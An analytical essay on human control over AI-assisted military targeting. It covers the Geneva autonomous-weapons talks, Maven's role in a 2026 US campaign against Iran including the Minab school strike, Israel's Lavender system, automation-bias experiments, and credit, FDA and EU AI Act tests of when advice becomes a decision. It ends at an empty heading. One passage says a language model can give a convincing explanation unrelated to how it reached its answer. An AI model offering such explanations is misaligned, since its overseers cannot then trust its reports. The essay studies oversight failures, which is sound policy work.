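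Nomination looks like the best single place for human control over planned attacks on fixed targets, since a person there could catch all three errors under favourable conditions. An attack on a target that appears suddenly may leave no time for a separate nomination, so more depends on the system's design and on the person who attacks. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors and weapons, the components that find, validate and strike a target may also change with the circumstances. A rule that requires human control at a particular post could therefore cover a step that some attacks skip. A safer rule would name the decision, such as confirming a target's identity, and require that a person make it somewhere in the chain.

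### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

In the December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS), "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The draft didn't define the phrase, but the measures beneath it suggest that judgement is chiefly a person's assessment of what the law requires, and control is the ability to keep the weapon's effects within limits that people can foresee. The qualifier "context-appropriate" lets the amount of each vary, so a ship's gun that shoots down missiles on the open sea might need less than an armed drone over a city. British policy had already called attacks without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable, according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*.

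The draft listed five measures that states should take:

- Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including through learning during use.
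- Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

A separate passage called for judgement and control throughout the weapon's life, with realistic testing and training.

Most of this work happens before launch. A sensor-fused shell that searches a small area for a short time could satisfy much of the list, which does not require a person to approve each target. The draft addressed pace only by limiting what the weapon does alone, and it set no minimum time or staffing for the people who prepare an attack.

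The measures changed during the final year, and by July 2026 they no longer included the limit to military objects. The ICRC asked for a stricter version that would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects can change status, so a bus that soldiers borrowed yesterday may be civilian again when the weapon strikes. On 3 September the Chair also softened a paragraph on understanding the weapons, so that it required only that people *can* understand them. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair explained that understanding "is difficult to ensure". The new wording resembles the tracing condition, which a person can satisfy by being in a position to understand.

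As the Chair later told the parties, the elements the group adopted require control and human judgement and specify how people exercise them. The word "meaningful" had been prominent in the early talks, but the December draft did not use it. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, listed a September side event in its programme on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The ICRC kept the word, using it in the title of its November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

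According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the group adopted the report that it read the references to control and human judgement as setting no new legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law. Its delegate said that the references did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon could navigate and protect itself within parameters that a person had authorised. Another United Nations transcript records Russia's delegate telling the preparatory meeting for the review conference that human control was important, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves.

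Türkiye's point about constant supervision is fair, since the December draft didn't ask for it and Article 36's 2013 briefing treated limits on area and time as a form of control. The claim that the text adds no duty is more damaging. Article 36 observed in 2013 that existing law doesn't explicitly require meaningful human control over each attack, and on Türkiye's reading it still doesn't. Russia's approach weakens the phrase further, because an army that gives its analysts six minutes per target could call that its chosen form of control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation at a consultation in January wanted a ban on systems that don't allow such control, which would have made the phrase a test that a weapon could fail.

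### Who answers when many people decide

One objection to distributed control is that if everyone had a little control, perhaps nobody is answerable. After the bomb hits the builders' merchant, the pilot can say that the commander approved the target. The commander relied on the analyst, the analyst relied on the recommender, and the company that made the recommender had told the army to check its output.

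Supporters can reply by assigning a named person to each decision. One person would confirm the location, another the target's identity and another the estimate of civilian harm, and the army would record what each saw. Under the tracing condition, the person named must also understand the system, which rules out appointing a junior officer just to take the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible when they did not have the knowledge and opportunity to act is unfair and may also fail in court.

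Naming a person for each check is not enough, because several checks may miss the same errors if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose a targeting database contains 800 wrong coordinates, and four people check each strike, each of whom would catch half of the errors alone. If their checks are independent, the number of errors halves four times, and 50 get through. If all four rely on the same faulty map, they catch the same half, and 400 get through, as many as with a single check. A rule on distributed control should therefore specify which checks must use separate evidence.

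People who want human control at the final attack face the opposite objection, that the last approval may be a formality. They can answer that this depends on the conditions, since a pilot with a live camera, the authority to refuse and a few minutes to think has more control than someone who presses a button when a light comes on. But Cummings notes that even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, which can be too slow against incoming rockets. Human control over rocket defences therefore has to come earlier, through limits on where and when they may fire.

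## Do people still decide when software proposes the targets?

Leaving software that recommends targets outside weapons rules makes sense only if a person actually checks its recommendations before an attack. The most recent evidence on how well people do this comes from the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

### How the Maven Smart System works

American staff planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps people plan strikes. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and that Palantir took its place. In February 2024 US Central Command, the headquarters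 for operations in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped to identify targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes this as the first such American statement about individual strikes.

The work runs roughly as follows:

1. Maven collects satellite images, drone footage, intercepted communications and other data, from more than 150 feeds in all.
2. Computer vision models pick out military equipment such as aircraft and tanks, and highlight changes since earlier images.
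3. A map shows possible targets in yellow. It outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue.
4. Staff choose among the possible targets. The system can suggest some, help to rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions a strike would need.
5. A commander decides whether to attack.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that staff do this by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. However, the system can outline a school in blue as a no-strike zone only if its data identify it as a school.

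The published accuracy figures date from 2024. In that Pentagon data, which Air Force Times repeated after the Iran campaign began, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Palantir may have improved the software since then. Recognising an object is also a different task from knowing what people use a building for.

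Accounts differ on how large a role the language model inside Maven plays, and the smaller role looks more likely. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti, who spoke to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents and Maven draws on the results. Defense One (2026) also treats the chatbot as one part of a larger system, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that the chatbot had apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets.

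Summarising can still affect who dies. If an analyst reads one paragraph instead of six reports, and that paragraph leaves out the sentence saying a naval building has become a clinic, the analyst has no reason to ask about the building.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. The total passed 13,000 in 38 days, according to an 8 April White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of the strikes.

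These totals don't show how many targets the software proposed. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reported that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, but a count of options isn't a count of attacks, and many attacks began with older lists. Albergotti's sources said Central Command has compiled its list of fixed sites over decades, with military lawyers scrutinizing it, and that AI is mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets.

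Dividing the available time by the number of targets gives a rough idea of how closely anyone could have checked them. If ten teams had shared the first day's targets equally and worked for all 24 hours, each team would have had 100 targets and 14.4 minutes for each one (1,440 minutes ÷ 100). The number of teams is an assumption, so the table varies it. The last column spreads the 13,000 targets evenly over 38 days, or about 342 a day.

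| Review teams (assumed) | Minutes per target, first day | Minutes per target, average day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 42.1 |
| 28 | 40.3 | 117.9 |

A forty-minute check of every target would therefore have required 28 teams on the first day but only ten on an average day. The calculation also assumes that all the reviewing happened on the day of the attack. According to Albergotti, human reviewers normally look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. With two full days, ten teams would have had 28.8 minutes for each of the first day's targets, or 14.4 minutes if two teams had to examine every target separately.

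Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

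The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. A strategy launched in 2022 called for real-time maps of where civilians were and a closer analysis of risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. In July 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had gone from ten people to one. On a day like the first, one person working all 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each target.

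### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day, American forces hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the Iranian military, and had once been part of that base. Boys studied on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, though many reports called it a girls' school.

Airwars (2026) reconstructed the morning from dozens of sources. When staff learned that war had begun, they closed the school and telephoned parents to collect their children. Many parents said they had half an hour or less. A surviving teacher said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. According to a Red Crescent doctor, the principal had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area too.

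Later reports gave a lower death toll than early ones, and the lower figures are better supported because they rest on identified victims. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, and Iranian state media said 168. On 9 April the county prosecutor announced a final figure of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars lists at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council counted at least 178 civilian deaths in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. They attributed 22 of these to Lamerd, which leaves about 156 for the school.

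The UN investigators concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building, and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The US government has said only that the deaths "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

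The school was on the target list because American records still described the building as military. It was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to New York Times reporting that Gizmodo summarised. The Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless labelled the school a target and passed the label to Central Command.

An analyst had spotted the mistake in 2019 and recorded the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no connection to the official database from which the military develops its targets, and the note never reached a commander. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards and nobody updated the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

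A reviewer might have found the school by spending a few minutes on a different source, but not by spending longer rereading that entry. An internet search could have turned it up, and even a scan of Iranian business listings did. The 14.4 minutes in the calculation would have been enough for that search if it had been someone's job to do it.

### Blaming people and blaming software

In March the reporting mostly blamed people. Albergotti's sources said officials had missed subtle changes in the satellite images, and that analysts had overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it. The sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a part, citing the investigation.

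In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had cited overreliance on AI. In late November, O'Connor listed three causes given in media reports: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI.

These accounts are compatible, since people produced the wrong label years before the war and others may then have trusted a system that repeated it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI amplifies existing failures but did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. A wrong database entry is much more dangerous when a headquarters is working through a thousand targets than when analysts take days over each one and ask colleagues about it.

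"Overreliance" could mean several things here. If staff assumed that someone had checked the building because it was in Maven, they need a clearer display. If they skipped a check because they thought the software had made it unnecessary, the check should be compulsory. If they knew the data were old but had no time to do anything about it, they need fewer targets or more analysts.

The Pentagon could say which of these happened. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. The Pentagon had still not published the findings on 26 November. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure for testing the intelligence behind a target. A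 former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

### What each position would have required before the strike

A rule based on direct function would have required very little, because Maven has no warhead, people chose the building, and a missile that flies to coordinates a person has approved is not an autonomous weapon. Defenders of such a rule might add that people must genuinely make the selection. In Minab they probably did, in the sense that analysts had put the site on a list and reviewers had left it there, but the selection was still wrong.

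Classifying systems by what they enable would have brought Maven under regulation before the war. A regulator could have asked how many more attacks it made possible, how often its sources were out of date, and what happened when testers fed it a civilian building with a military label. That last test might have exposed the problem, but the most dangerous component was an ageing database that used no AI, so the regulator would also have had to examine everything connected to Maven. Article 36's proposed halt on AI target recommendations would not have removed the school from a list that people had compiled, although it might have slowed the campaign enough for someone to notice the error.

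Rules about conduct already required commanders to do everything feasible to verify that the target was military, including an internet search when the information is public. That duty did not prevent the attack, and more than nine months later no one outside the government knows whether the Pentagon thinks anyone breached it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would have taken effect too late to protect the school, but it could have applied to the remaining 37 days of the 38-day campaign.

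A rule protecting human control would have come closest to addressing the actual failure if it had required a named person to confirm what the building was, using a source independent of the target database. It would also have had to make vetting compulsory and give analysts a way to get corrections into the official record. Requiring only that a human approve each strike would have changed nothing, because the targeting process already included human approval.

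### Lavender and the Gospel

The same dispute arose earlier over Israel's war in Gaza. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, lists the Gospel and Lavender among the systems Israel has used for years to combine intelligence and recommend targets. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that an AI-assisted system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, whereas intelligence staff had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

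Lavender identified people as potential targets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army treated its output almost like a human decision. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The officers said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

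One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there, and checking each person's sex would have removed only the women among them.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must independently examine each target to make sure it complies with international law and the military's own orders.

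Part of the disagreement is about words, because a database that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants could fit both descriptions. The disagreement about the checks is factual. Six officers who worked with the system gave serious evidence about their own units, but they spoke anonymously, and their accounts can't establish what every analyst did. The army could have rebutted them by releasing figures on how long its analysts spent on each name and what share they rejected.

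### Experiments on automation bias

Armies don't disclose how often people follow a machine that is wrong, but researchers can measure this in experiments. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, is one of the largest such studies, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as belonging to their own side or an adversary. Some then received advice and could change their answers. The researchers attributed the advice to either a human analyst or an AI system and described it as more or less thoroughly tested.

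People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Harder tasks and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also affected people's responses. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make analysts more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. However, the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

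Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to an air strike in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or allies. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave advice, and participants could change their answers. They did not know that the advice was random.

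When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time. Their first answers were right in about 70% of cases and their final answers in about 50%, no better than chance. Making a judgement first did not stop most participants from giving it up, although a common suggestion is that analysts should record their own judgement before they see the software's.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem either. In a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. After statistical adjustment, those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, although they were free to ignore the advice.

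The amount of work it takes to disagree also affects how people review a system's proposals. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions on images. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. Targeting software may create the same incentive to accept proposals if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation.

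Together these studies make it implausible that simply having a human approval step catches most errors. They can't be used to estimate an error rate for Central Command. A military analyst may have weeks of experience with a system and colleagues to consult, which would help, but may also be exhausted and have a commander waiting. Participants in Holbrook's study also had good reason to trust their own eyes over the robot, whereas a reviewer checking the school in Minab would have found that the old image and the military label agreed.

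### Could the software prevent mistakes?

Supporters of these tools can argue that the problem at Minab was too little software. A program could compare the latest satellite picture with older ones and detect a new wall and a separate entrance. It could also search public maps for every address on a target list, which no human team has time to do. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine.

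The American military has since moved in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarising a Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an analyst who finds an error must get someone else to fix it.

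To see how much such a checker might help, suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets are mislabelled civilian buildings. The checker flags eight of them, along with about 50 (5%) of the correctly labelled targets. If ten teams working for 24 hours examine only the 58 flagged targets, they can spend about four hours on each and will probably find all eight errors.

The other two civilian buildings would then get no human review, because the software had not flagged them. The teams could reduce this risk by keeping half their time for the 942 unflagged targets. They would have about two hours for each flagged target and between seven and eight minutes for each of the rest. Whether this is better than spending 14.4 minutes on every target depends on how good the checker is and whether analysts still look seriously at targets it has passed.

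The evidence that such tools have reduced civilian deaths is weak. Albergotti compares them to self-driving cars, but developers of those cars can count crashes per mile, and no comparable figures exist for air strikes. Brennan cites a general who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. This is a real benefit, but it protects the crews rather than civilians. Maven's changes may well help civilians, but the military has published no before-and-after comparison.

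Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the benefits have been slow to appear partly because militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians. Lewis also said that mistakes often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that an AI system that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. In Lewis's view, whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

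### Records that would settle the question

The most obvious figure to ask for is the rejection rate, the share of proposed targets that people reject. A rate near zero over thousands of proposals would be alarming, but the rate is hard to interpret alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A careful team that rejects exactly those 50 has a rejection rate of 5%, but so does a careless team that rejects 50 at random and, on average, approves 47 or 48 of the wrong ones.

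Trainers could test whether analysts judge the proposed targets or merely approve them by planting errors in exercises. They would add civilian sites falsely labeled as military to the list and count how many the analysts caught. About 100 such cases would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within ten percentage points. The trainers should also give the same cases to analysts who don't have the software, to see whether people do better or worse with it.

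Logs from real operations could then show whether analysts had the conditions to catch errors reliably. The logs would need to record how long each reviewer had a target open, which sources they consulted and how old those sources were. Time alone is a poor measure because a target can stay open while the analyst does something else. If exercises showed that analysts catch 30% of errors in five minutes and 80% in forty, a log full of five-minute reviews would be strong evidence that approval had become a formality.

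Investigators would also have to link these records to each strike that killed civilians, to learn whether the software had proposed the target, whether anyone had objected, and what happened to the objection. Such a record would have shown that nobody answered the warning in the analyst's 2019 note. Much of this information is secret for good reasons, but rejection rates, catch rates and median review times reveal no sources or locations. The Pentagon could publish those figures and show the underlying logs to a congressional committee or an inspector general with the necessary clearance.

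## When does advice count as a decision? Tests from credit, medicine and EU law

An army can truthfully say that people made every decision even if its analysts approve nearly everything a program proposes. Banks, hospitals and employers can say the same about their own software, so civil regulators have had to work out when advice is influential enough that the law should treat it as a decision. Defenders of weapons rules based on direct function need a similar test, and their critics doubt that anyone can write one. European data protection law, American medical device law and the EU's AI Act each use a different test.

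### The credit score that was already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a negative report on her. SCHUFA estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. OQ asked to see her data and have some of it erased. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

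Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a score can meet all three conditions by itself.

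The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's processing was automated. For the third condition, it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played a "determining role", producing it was already a decision, even though the bank was the one that refused the loan.

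The Court worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA could have called its score a preparatory step and would not have owed OQ an explanation. The bank might have owed her one, but banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. A targeting chain can have the same gap when the analyst relies on the recommender and the company that made the recommender says the army should have checked its recommendations.

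A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, whether or not the person complains. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result.

The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. The Wiesbaden judges had expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how lenders use a score and not how agencies produce one. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible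 explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

A weakness of the SCHUFA test is that it depends on how the agency's customer uses the score. If one bank follows a score automatically and another treats it as one fact among many, the score counts as a decision only at the first bank, and the agency may not know which bank is which. The CJEU also didn't set a percentage for "almost all cases". A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove reliance by itself, and neither does a low rejection rate for targets.

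### Four conditions for clinical software

American law looks at whether a professional can check the advice. In December 2016 Congress removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers need not meet the requirements for devices, which can include approval before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces those requirements. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which a program must meet to be exempt:

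1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from sensors such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, or supports them, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

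The fourth condition is the most relevant to target recommenders. The FDA recommends that makers satisfy it by stating what the program is for and what data it needs, and by explaining in plain language how they developed and tested it. The program should also show the clinician when data on the particular patient are missing or unexpected. Makers may use other methods that also allow independent review.

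Clinicians need time for such a review, so the FDA treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the fourth condition. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and a few test results can avoid device regulation, but it remains a regulated device if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. That cut-off is not fixed, however. At a public briefing in March 2026, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that some software predicting harm within 24 hours might still avoid device regulation.

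The FDA issued this version of its guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January that had replaced the 2022 version. The four conditions are in the statute and did not change, but the FDA now reads them differently. It used to consider time pressure under the third condition and now considers it only under the fourth. It still regards a program that gives a single specific recommendation as failing the third condition, but it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

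Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions the statute did not contain, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner presented the 6 January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", and that the agency made it without asking for public comment. A reasonable argument for the leniency towards single recommendations is that, if a program lost its exemption for naming one treatment, its maker would have a reason to pad the list with treatments no doctor would choose.

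The fourth condition requires that clinicians be able to check the advice, but they may not do so in practice. The doctors in the Pakistani trial were free to reject the errors planted in the language model's advice, but still did worse because of them. The FDA acknowledges that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when they must act urgently. It may ask a maker for usability tests, but it doesn't specifically recommend which tests would show that clinicians can review the advice properly. It also says that software built on a large language model can qualify if clinicians can review the basis for its advice. That will be hard to establish, because such a model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it produced the answer.

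### Article 6 of the EU AI Act

Article 6 of the AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, not by how far people rely on them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two routes into this class. One covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. The other covers listed uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, migration and essential services such as credit.

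The intended purpose is whatever the provider, usually the developer, says the system is for in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A person's involvement has "no effect on the classification", in the words of the European Commission's draft, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants cannot take it out of the high-risk class by adding a button for a manager to approve each rejection. Under Article 6, human oversight is a duty that comes with the high-risk class. This approach answers the worry that armies could escape a functional rule by adding an approval step.

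A provider can nevertheless exempt a system that falls within a listed use if the system does only one of these things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the text.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person reviews it properly.
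- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The European Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. Software at a visa office may scan applications, file them in fixed folders and mark duplicates under the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. It loses that exemption if it ranks the documents or labels some "less useful", because its output then guides the official's attention. Similarly, a program does preparatory work if it shows a benefits officer the relevant law, but not if it recommends a result in a particular case.

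No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour, reliability, movements or other personal characteristics. A program that predicts how likely a traveller is to break the law profiles people, but a customs program that estimates the risk of a shipping container from its route and contents does not.

The draft also addresses two ways developers might avoid the rules. A developer might divide one system into several programs that each look harmless. The European Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A developer might also sell a general assistant and leave its uses open. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. The Commission would treat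 a system presented as suitable for almost everything as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

Providers make the first assessment themselves and benefit from a lenient one, so checks on them are important. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market, and the draft says it must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

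The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives delays in writing the technical standards as one reason. The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* by Secure Privacy, a compliance company. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

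### One target list under three tests

Suppose a program uses satellite images and intercepted calls to score 500 sites on how likely they are to be military. Each morning it gives analysts a ranked list of the top twenty. The analysts accept or reject each site, and a commander orders the attacks. None of the three laws governs this program. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, the GDPR does not cover national security, and the American rules concern medicine. The table applies their tests to the program by analogy.

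| Test | What it measures | Who must show it | How someone could game it | Result for the target list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the user relies on the output | The company must show that it complies with data protection law; courts establish how far users rely on the score | Reject a few proposals for show, or spread the judgement over several scores | A decision if a high rank nearly always leads to an attack |
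| US clinical software exemption | Whether a professional can review the basis for the advice | The maker judges its own product; the FDA can ask for evidence | Supply explanations nobody has time to read, or describe urgent software as routine | Regulated, because it analyses images and signals |
| AI Act, Article 6 | The purpose the provider gives the system | The provider documents its assessment; authorities can check it | Describe the purpose vaguely, or call ranking "sorting" | High-risk whoever approves the attacks, if legislators listed targeting as a use |

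In its guidance, the FDA accepts a prioritised list of treatments as support, provided the doctor can review the reasons for it, while the European Commission says ranking is likely to influence an assessment too much to be a narrow procedural task. For targeting, the Commission's view fits the evidence better, since analysts who see twenty sites at the top of a screen may never look at the other 480. The FDA's approach is more useful for designing the screen, which could show analysts what evidence is missing.

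Whether Israel's Lavender system made decisions under the SCHUFA test depends on how analysts used its output. Intelligence officers' accounts suggest that analysts generally did little more than confirm it, in which case marking a name was itself the decision. The Israeli military says analysts examined every target independently, which would make the system's output only information. Establishing which account is right would require records of what the analysts did.

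Article 6 would be easier for an outsider to apply, because an official could read the contract and the manual. According to the officers, Lavender evaluated people from personal data, so it would count as profiling and could not be exempt. The Gospel proposes buildings as targets. If it used no personal data about the people in them, it would not count as profiling, just as the customs program does not. It would still not be merely preparatory, because it recommends particular targets.

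The tests also work at different times. An authority can apply Article 6 before an army buys a program, since it needs only the documents, and the army could use the result to decide which programs need scrutiny. Once there is a working version, the authority can test whether analysts are able to review the program's reasons, and the army could use that to decide whether the program is ready. The authority can measure reliance only after people have used the program for a while, which could show the army whether analysts have stopped checking. Using all three tests would leave fewer opportunities for gaming than using any one alone. For example, token rejections could lower measured reliance on a program, but they would not change its purpose under Article 6.

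### Where the comparison with war breaks down

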